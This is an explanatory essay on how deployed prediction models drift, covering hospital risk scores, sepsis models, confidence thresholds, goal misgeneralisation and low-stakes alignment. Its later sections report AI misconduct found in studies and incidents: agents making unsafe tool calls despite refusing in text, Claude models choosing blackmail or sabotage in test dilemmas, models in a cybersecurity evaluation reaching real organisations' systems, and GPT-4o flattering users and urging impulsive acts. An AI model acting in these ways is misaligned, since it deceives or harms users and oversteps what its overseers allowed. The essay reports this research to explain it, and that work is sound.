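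In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate kept growing for the regression models, while it stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

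Over the period, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Under pure label shift, the odds formula would have lowered a 20% prediction to about 16.5%. But patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between model types to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. The models drifted because the researchers deliberately left them unchanged. Label delay was not the obstacle, since this outcome occurs during the hospital stay.

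The more flexible models may not always have an advantage. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also examined deaths within 30 days of admission and found that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The 2025 review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed close to calibrated in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees became somewhat overconfident.

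EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk rose to 7.6% and deaths fell to 2.8%, so the score overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.7. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline.

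The predicted risk of death rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But deaths fell, and the researchers suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. This looks like covariate shift and concept shift together, each widening the gap between predicted and actual deaths.

### A national risk score

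The US Veterans Health Administration calculates a weekly risk score for more than five million patients. Version 2.5 of the score, trained on 2016 data and introduced in January 2019, estimates the chance that a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Patients with scores in the top tenth count as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for every December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with patients' outcomes.

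| Date of score | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | High-risk patients who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The score was stable for the first three years, but after that its average prediction was about a quarter too high. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change between 2016 and 2020 added 18,288 false positives, bringing the total to about 470,000. The AUROC remained stable, but calibration was poor among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

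Most of the fall in the last column follows from the lower base rate. The actual rate fell by 21%, and cutting 18.3% by the same proportion gives 14.5%, close to the observed 14.3%. The ranking had hardly changed, since the top tenth included about 48% of the patients who went on to have the outcome in both 2016 and 2020.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often veterans visited clinics, had laboratory tests and entered hospital. The pandemic is probably only part of the explanation, because the largest drop came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and the outcome window for the 2019 scores closed in March 2020, before most of the disruption. Their separate analyses of the years before and during the pandemic compare 2016 with 2018, and 2019 with 2020, so neither covers the change from 2018 to 2019. Changes in record-keeping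 might have contributed, as might extra care that the new score prompted.

Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted, but this did not reduce the drift. Recalibration would correct the probabilities but not change which patients count as high-risk, because the agency converts the probabilities to percentile ranks. The agency could restore the old hit rate only by flagging fewer patients or ranking them better.

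Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023, almost two years after the last outcome. Outcomes took 90 days to arrive, so label delay explains only a small part of the time before this drift became public.

### Four live systems

Most of these studies rebuilt old predictions from stored data, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. It measured calibration by the calibration slope, which is the number a in Platt scaling fitted to the new outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a prediction of 90% should be 83% and one of 10% should be 17%.

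Each cell in the last two columns gives the value before launch, in the first six months of use, and later.

| System | Wait for outcomes | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on wards | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
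| D: 30-day outcomes, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened within six months while the AUROC barely changed. Kopanitsa concludes that monitoring the AUROC alone would have delayed detection. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while the margin of error for its calibration slope still included 1.

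The decline had little connection with patients' demographics and a much stronger one with missing inputs, especially in systems A and B, where recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were increasingly missing when the model made its prediction. Hospitals can count missing inputs immediately, so Kopanitsa recommends using them as an early warning and outcomes as later confirmation. Four systems at one organisation are too few to show that missing data caused the decline, and the warning could fail where inputs stay complete but their meaning changes.

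Kopanitsa excluded any system that staff had retrained or whose alert thresholds had changed, so nobody corrected the remaining systems during the study. This makes the decline easier to interpret, but it also leaves out cases where staff noticed a problem and fixed it.

### What updating achieved

Davis and colleagues later tested a method that monitors a model and selects the smallest update that will restore its performance. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the results for a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. Over six years, the method selected one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

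Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured the effect of a fixed schedule. Their model predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will be admitted, and adding up its probabilities gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. They trained it on visits to one Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023.

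| Model | AUROC | ECE | Average daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2016–2017 | 0.860 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| Original, 2018–2023 | 0.875 | 0.047 | 7.4 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 0.026 | 4.0 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 0.028 | 4.5 |

Without updates, the model ranked patients better in the later period than in its training years, but its calibration error nearly quadrupled. An error of 7.4 beds is substantial for a hospital that admitted about 62 emergency patients a day. Patients' recorded complaints had changed the most, and people were also returning to the emergency department more often. Performance was worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

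Retraining roughly halved both errors, but doing it twice as often brought no further gain. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because each retraining used all the data since 2016, which gave recent visits little weight. Late labels were not the cause, since the outcome arrives within a day or so. Even with retraining, the error in beds grew over the six years.

More frequent retraining helped in a simulation of a children's emergency department. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.052 with no retraining and 0.031 with weekly retraining. The Brier score improved less, from 0.123 to 0.113.

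Recalibrating a model on old outcomes can improve calibration very little. *An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to hospital records from 2014 to 2024 and applied it to 1,021 records from 2025. The model still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.892, but its calibration slope was only 0.40, which indicates overconfident predictions. Platt scaling raised the slope to 0.435 and lowered the ECE from 0.080 to 0.076. Some of the overconfidence may come from overfitting rather than drift.

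A model's ranking can also fail after a shift. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) covers a period in which managers reorganised staff and fewer callers hung up. Models trained on basic inputs before the change had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 afterwards, so they tended to rank callers in the wrong order. Recalibration that preserves the order cannot fix this. The best model trained on data from after the change had an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.006.

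### Epic's sepsis model: poor transfer

The best-known failure of a clinical model provides little evidence about drift. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

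The hospital stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). A single result covering less than a year cannot show a decline. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects differences in both the definition of sepsis and the patients studied.

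Results at other hospitals also suggest poor transfer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A silent trial before launch could have revealed the problem within days or weeks, once the diagnoses were confirmed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Local training was probably only part of the reason for the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model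 and the definition of sepsis used in training, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes.

Even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each system adopted the new version and pooled each site's results over time, so their results do not show how long the improvement lasts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

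### Do 91% of models degrade?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) report in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that 91% of the models they tested degraded over time. They used 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They applied four types of model to each dataset, which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset.

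For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data ending at a random date t₀ and tested it dT days later. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The design's strengths are that it uses many starting dates, which makes one unusual month less likely to determine the result, and that it includes only pairs that predicted well at first.

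The study's weak point is its headline figure of 91%, because Vela and colleagues do not say how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. The figure might include both a 5% rise that later reversed and a tenfold rise. In one later analysis they treat a relative error below 2 as accurate, but only for two sample datasets.

The 128 pairs are also far from independent, because share prices tend to rise and fall together, storms delay flights at many airports, and four models on one dataset face the same changes. A random forest cannot predict a share price above the highest in its training year, so it will fail on any share that keeps rising. If the error is measured in dollars, a model that is always off by 1% will have four times the squared error after a price doubles, although its forecasts are just as accurate in percentage terms.

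Vela and colleagues found that different models aged differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a linear model stayed accurate. This shows that some models are more sensitive than others to the same shift, which is useful to know when choosing one. Vela and colleagues argue instead that this "AI aging" is separate from changes in the data, but a trained model that nobody updates is a fixed rule, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. All the tasks were numerical forecasts, and the study did not measure calibration.

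### Splitting data by date

The benchmark *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests models on data from after their training period. It uses five dated collections: school portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of scientific papers. The portrait classifier, for example, is trained on photographs taken before 1970 and tested on later ones. The paper titles include a clear concept shift, in which the phrase "neural network attack" first suggested computer security and later machine learning.

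Yao and colleagues found that performance was on average 20% lower in later periods than on held-out cases from the training period. None of the 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, closed the gap. The average drop was similar in a second test, where they updated the models over time and evaluated them on the next few periods.

Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially and gradually, so the 20% does not estimate how much a typical model loses. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare remedies for such a decline, but not to estimate how common it is. The benchmark scores accuracy or AUROC, so it does not test whether confidence fell along with performance. Later research has reused some of the data for other questions, as Botos and colleagues did with the portraits and satellite images in their tests of label delay.

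### Stable models and missing records

Some models lose little performance over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data had an AUROC of 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, so newer data were not always better. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery and runs inside a hospital's record system. Its AUROC had fallen only modestly since development, even though the patients differed from those in the original data.

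Both results concern ranking, which also held up in the kidney-injury and heart-surgery records while calibration got worse. The veterans' risk score is better evidence of stability, because its average prediction matched the actual rate for three years.

These cases are not a random sample of the models in use. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about a model that works as expected for five years, while a failure at hundreds of hospitals makes the news. Researchers studying drift may also choose periods with a known disruption, such as the pandemic. This selection would make decline look more common than it is.

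Other choices can hide poor performance. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require authors to test a new model on outside data, the authors may report only a setting where it did well. Hospitals may withdraw a bad model without publishing anything, and many never collect the outcomes that would reveal a problem. To estimate fairly how often models drift, researchers would need to list models at launch and run the same checks on all of them, including those that staff later corrected or switched off.

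## From misplaced confidence to uncorrected behaviour

A hospital risk score that is too high misleads the doctor, but the doctor can still disagree with it. Many systems instead act automatically when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and abstain or ask a person when it is below. A wrong probability can then cause a wrong action, and nobody learns of the error until the outcome arrives.

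### What a threshold does with a wrong probability

Suppose a wrong automatic action costs a company €100 and asking a person costs €10. If the model is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · €100. That is less than €10 when

p > 1 − 10/100 = 0.90

so the company sets its threshold at 0.90. The system takes 1,000 automatic actions a day, of which 95% are right, and each action costs €5 on average.

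After the data shift, the model's confidence stays the same, but only 80% of the actions above the threshold are right. Outcomes take 30 days to arrive.

| | As expected | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 50 | 200 |
| Errors in 30 days | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Cost of those errors | €150,000 | €600,000 |

The system makes 6,000 errors before the company can confirm the first one. Asking a person about all 30,000 cases would have cost €300,000.

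Once outcomes start to arrive, a sudden shift is easy to detect. The first day's outcomes contain 200 errors instead of 50, and chance alone would rarely add more than about 14. Nearly all the damage therefore happens before outcomes arrive. A gradual shift takes longer to notice. If accuracy falls by half a point a day until it reaches 80%, the first day's outcomes contain about 55 errors, which looks normal. The excess becomes clear around day 35, by which time the system has made about 4,800 errors.

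Underconfidence is easier to spot because it sends too many cases to reviewers, and their workload rises the same day. Overconfidence leaves the workload unchanged or reduces it. Reviewers normally see only the cases below the threshold. If they also checked 20 random automatic actions a day, they would find about 20 errors in five days instead of the expected 5. They would then detect the shift after the model had made about 1,000 errors instead of 6,000, provided they can tell whether an action was correct without waiting for the outcome.

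*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described this danger early on. In one of its examples, a classifier makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. In another, an agent overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region needs more electricity. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system on new data to perform well often and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. Recognising poor performance depends on calibration under shift, which was unreliable in the experiments on image and language models. A system that asks for help also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

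### Good skills, wrong aim

Calibration concerns how likely a prediction or action is to succeed, which depends on how success is defined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that met the developers' definition in training but not afterwards. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills under shift but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on.

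The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

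Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, so training could not distinguish between the two goals. Suppose the agent also correctly predicted a 95% chance of finishing the level. That prediction would stay calibrated after the coin moved, so it would not reveal the problem. A prediction of the agent's chance of getting the coin would become miscalibrated, and the rewards would eventually show the error. But correcting this prediction would not make the agent go towards the coin. At best, a low predicted chance could trigger a request for help.

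Other games produced the same kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for using keys to open chests. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

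Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than a less capable one can by accident. But these agents played simple games, and saying they have goals is partly a choice of language. The failure resembles that of a classifier when a feature it relies on stops being informative.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese as the reward, however, Langosco's agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training. Developers also have to guess which features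 that occur together in training will occur separately in use.

New inputs can sometimes resolve ambiguity about the goal without new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information and went for the coin. This was one game with two obvious candidate goals, so it is weak evidence about more complicated tasks.

### From chat to action

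Training language models to refuse harmful requests leaves a similar ambiguity, because developers have done it largely with conversations. A model could satisfy that training by learning what to write without learning what to do when it can use tools such as a payment system or a patient database.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in a chat version and in versions where the model had tools. Fixed rules classified a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it lacked a required authorisation.

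| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure offers limited reassurance because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so they differed in wording as well as in tool access. All five models are fairly old and open-weight, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in six more capable models where the final text refused a request after the model had already attempted the forbidden call. Its tests included prompts written to defeat safety training, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

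Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Weaker activity predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86, so it could serve as a warning without outcome data. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

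Agents can also cause harm when the request is harmless. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should not delete important files. All 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information first, so in effect their threshold for acting was too low.

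Plaut then trained four of the models for safety on such tasks. About 84% of the safety gain remained after later training for helpfulness, so behaviour learned on agent tasks can last. But safer models were generally less helpful, even though the training data included agents that were both safe and helpful. Those agents often gathered information and then offered the user clear options.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that part of the problem is that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks. For a class of linear control problems, they prove that a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best controller that ignores safety. Examples from some tasks are then less useful for learning to do others safely. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter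 and a customer-records agent, models copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but copied the safe teacher much less accurately on new ones. The proof covers only one notion of safety, robustness to disturbances, so it doesn't imply that every safe habit is hard to transfer.

Training on conversations can change how agents act. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the main cause was safety training made up almost entirely of chat without tools. They first trained on responses in which the model behaved well in dilemmas much like the test, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the model's values reduced it to 3%.

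A small set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced misconduct to about 1%. The conversations involved no tools, and the model itself faced no dilemma. Without a final step that rewrote the responses to fit the company's written principles, the rate was 19%.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that simpler training on written refusals reduced harmful tool calls without affecting harmless ones in some models, but one small Llama model also made fewer harmless calls. The evidence suggests that chat training can carry over to actions, though developers have to test the actions to find out whether it has.

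A model can also pass one test of its actions and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but that Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models told they were in a simulation gained access to real organisations' systems from April onwards, and that the company discovered this in July. Anthropic later found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

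### The low-stakes argument

If training cannot anticipate every situation, developers can keep training the model as new situations arise. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), describes when this would be enough in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain.

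Under that assumption, shift is a temporary problem. The system performs badly on new inputs until developers retrain it on them, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens. The main task left is to find a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want.

The formal version compares the system with an aligned model over T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at step t and makes aligned decisions from then on. The total loss is then a sum of single-step losses:

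total loss = Σₜ [Uₜ(aligned output) − Uₜ(actual output)]

Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision, and k the latency, the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision. Christiano's target is a total loss of at most about

ρ · k · √T

This bound grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Standard theory gives such a bound for simple learning problems with convex losses. It does not cover neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar for them on heuristic grounds.

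The company with the threshold shows how much latency matters. If each day is one step, k is 30 and ρ is €100,000, the amount the company would lose in a day if all 1,000 actions went wrong. The most it could lose before learning anything, ρk, is €3 million. Ignoring constants, the bound is lower than the worst possible loss, ρT, only when √T is greater than 30, which takes 900 days. Joulani and colleagues' adversarial bound for simpler problems grows only with the square root of the delay, so it would become informative after about a month. Real losses would usually be far below either bound, but a company with €1 million in reserve could still fail before the average had time to improve.

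### Late outcomes and irreversible actions

Christiano acknowledges that some decisions get no feedback for years. He therefore proposes a weaker goal, that the system do as well in expectation as the aligned model, given what is known at the time. Developers would then train on a judgment of each decision instead of waiting for its result. This shortens the delay, but the judgment can also be wrong when the data shift, and developers would discover the error only from the late outcomes.

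The standard bound also assumes that the aligned model stays fixed. If concept shift keeps changing the right output, the average loss may level off above zero, as in the results on dynamic regret.

Irreversible actions undermine the premise directly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour and assume they can recover from mistakes. They instead let each round's payoff be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs. If every automatic action has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through 30,000 actions is

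0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With an error rate of one in 10,000, which would be excellent for card payments, disaster is almost certain during a single 30-day wait. To keep the total risk below 1%, each action's risk must be below about one in 3 million. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal for irreversible damage. Total regret must shrink towards zero as the planned period, T, gets longer, whereas Christiano's target allows it to grow with √T.

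Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that avoids both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense. As the planned number of rounds grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero. The mentor advises before the algorithm acts, so the algorithm doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But the mentor must be available in time and give good advice in the new situation. A deployed system that asks for help only when its confidence is low also loses this protection if data shift makes it overconfident.

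These objections limit where the argument applies but do not refute it, because Christiano uses the low-stakes assumption to define one part of the problem and treats catastrophes as the other. Companies can also bring the assumption closer to true by capping the number of automatic actions with pending outcomes, holding large payments for a day, or requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. These measures reduce the damage possible before the first outcome arrives, but they slow service.

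Such safeguards would not remove every danger. Christiano describes a world in which big changes can happen only in small pieces over thousands of days, but things could still get steadily worse if people did not understand what each piece was doing. In a review published with Christiano's post, a reader is more optimistic and considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved. The reader also notes that many accounts of AI risk now depend on abrupt and irreversible change, which the low-stakes assumption rules out.

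### Two chatbot failures that testing missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of a deployed chatbot that got worse without the company noticing at first. OpenAI's failure came from a change in training and Anthropic's from infrastructure faults, so neither involved a shift in user data. Both show that a fault can persist when the available measures do not detect it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

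OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

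A rating arrives within seconds, but the effects of bad advice may take months to appear. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted by Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". More frequent retraining on the same ratings could have made the model more sycophantic. In Christiano's terms, the training objective was wrong, and continued training corrects behaviour only if the objective is good. OpenAI's quick return to the old version fits his picture of a recoverable mistake, except that it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

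Anthropic took longer to find its faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

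Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed or reversed most of the faults between 2 and 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

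A fault affecting 0.8% of requests is hard to detect. If it made half of the affected answers wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points for an evaluation of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy. If the fault affected 16% of requests, accuracy would fall by 8 points, which the same evaluation would detect, but only if its questions went through the faulty servers.

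Monitoring the model's confidence might not have helped either. One bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A monitor that used those probabilities would have recorded high confidence in the wrong token. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.
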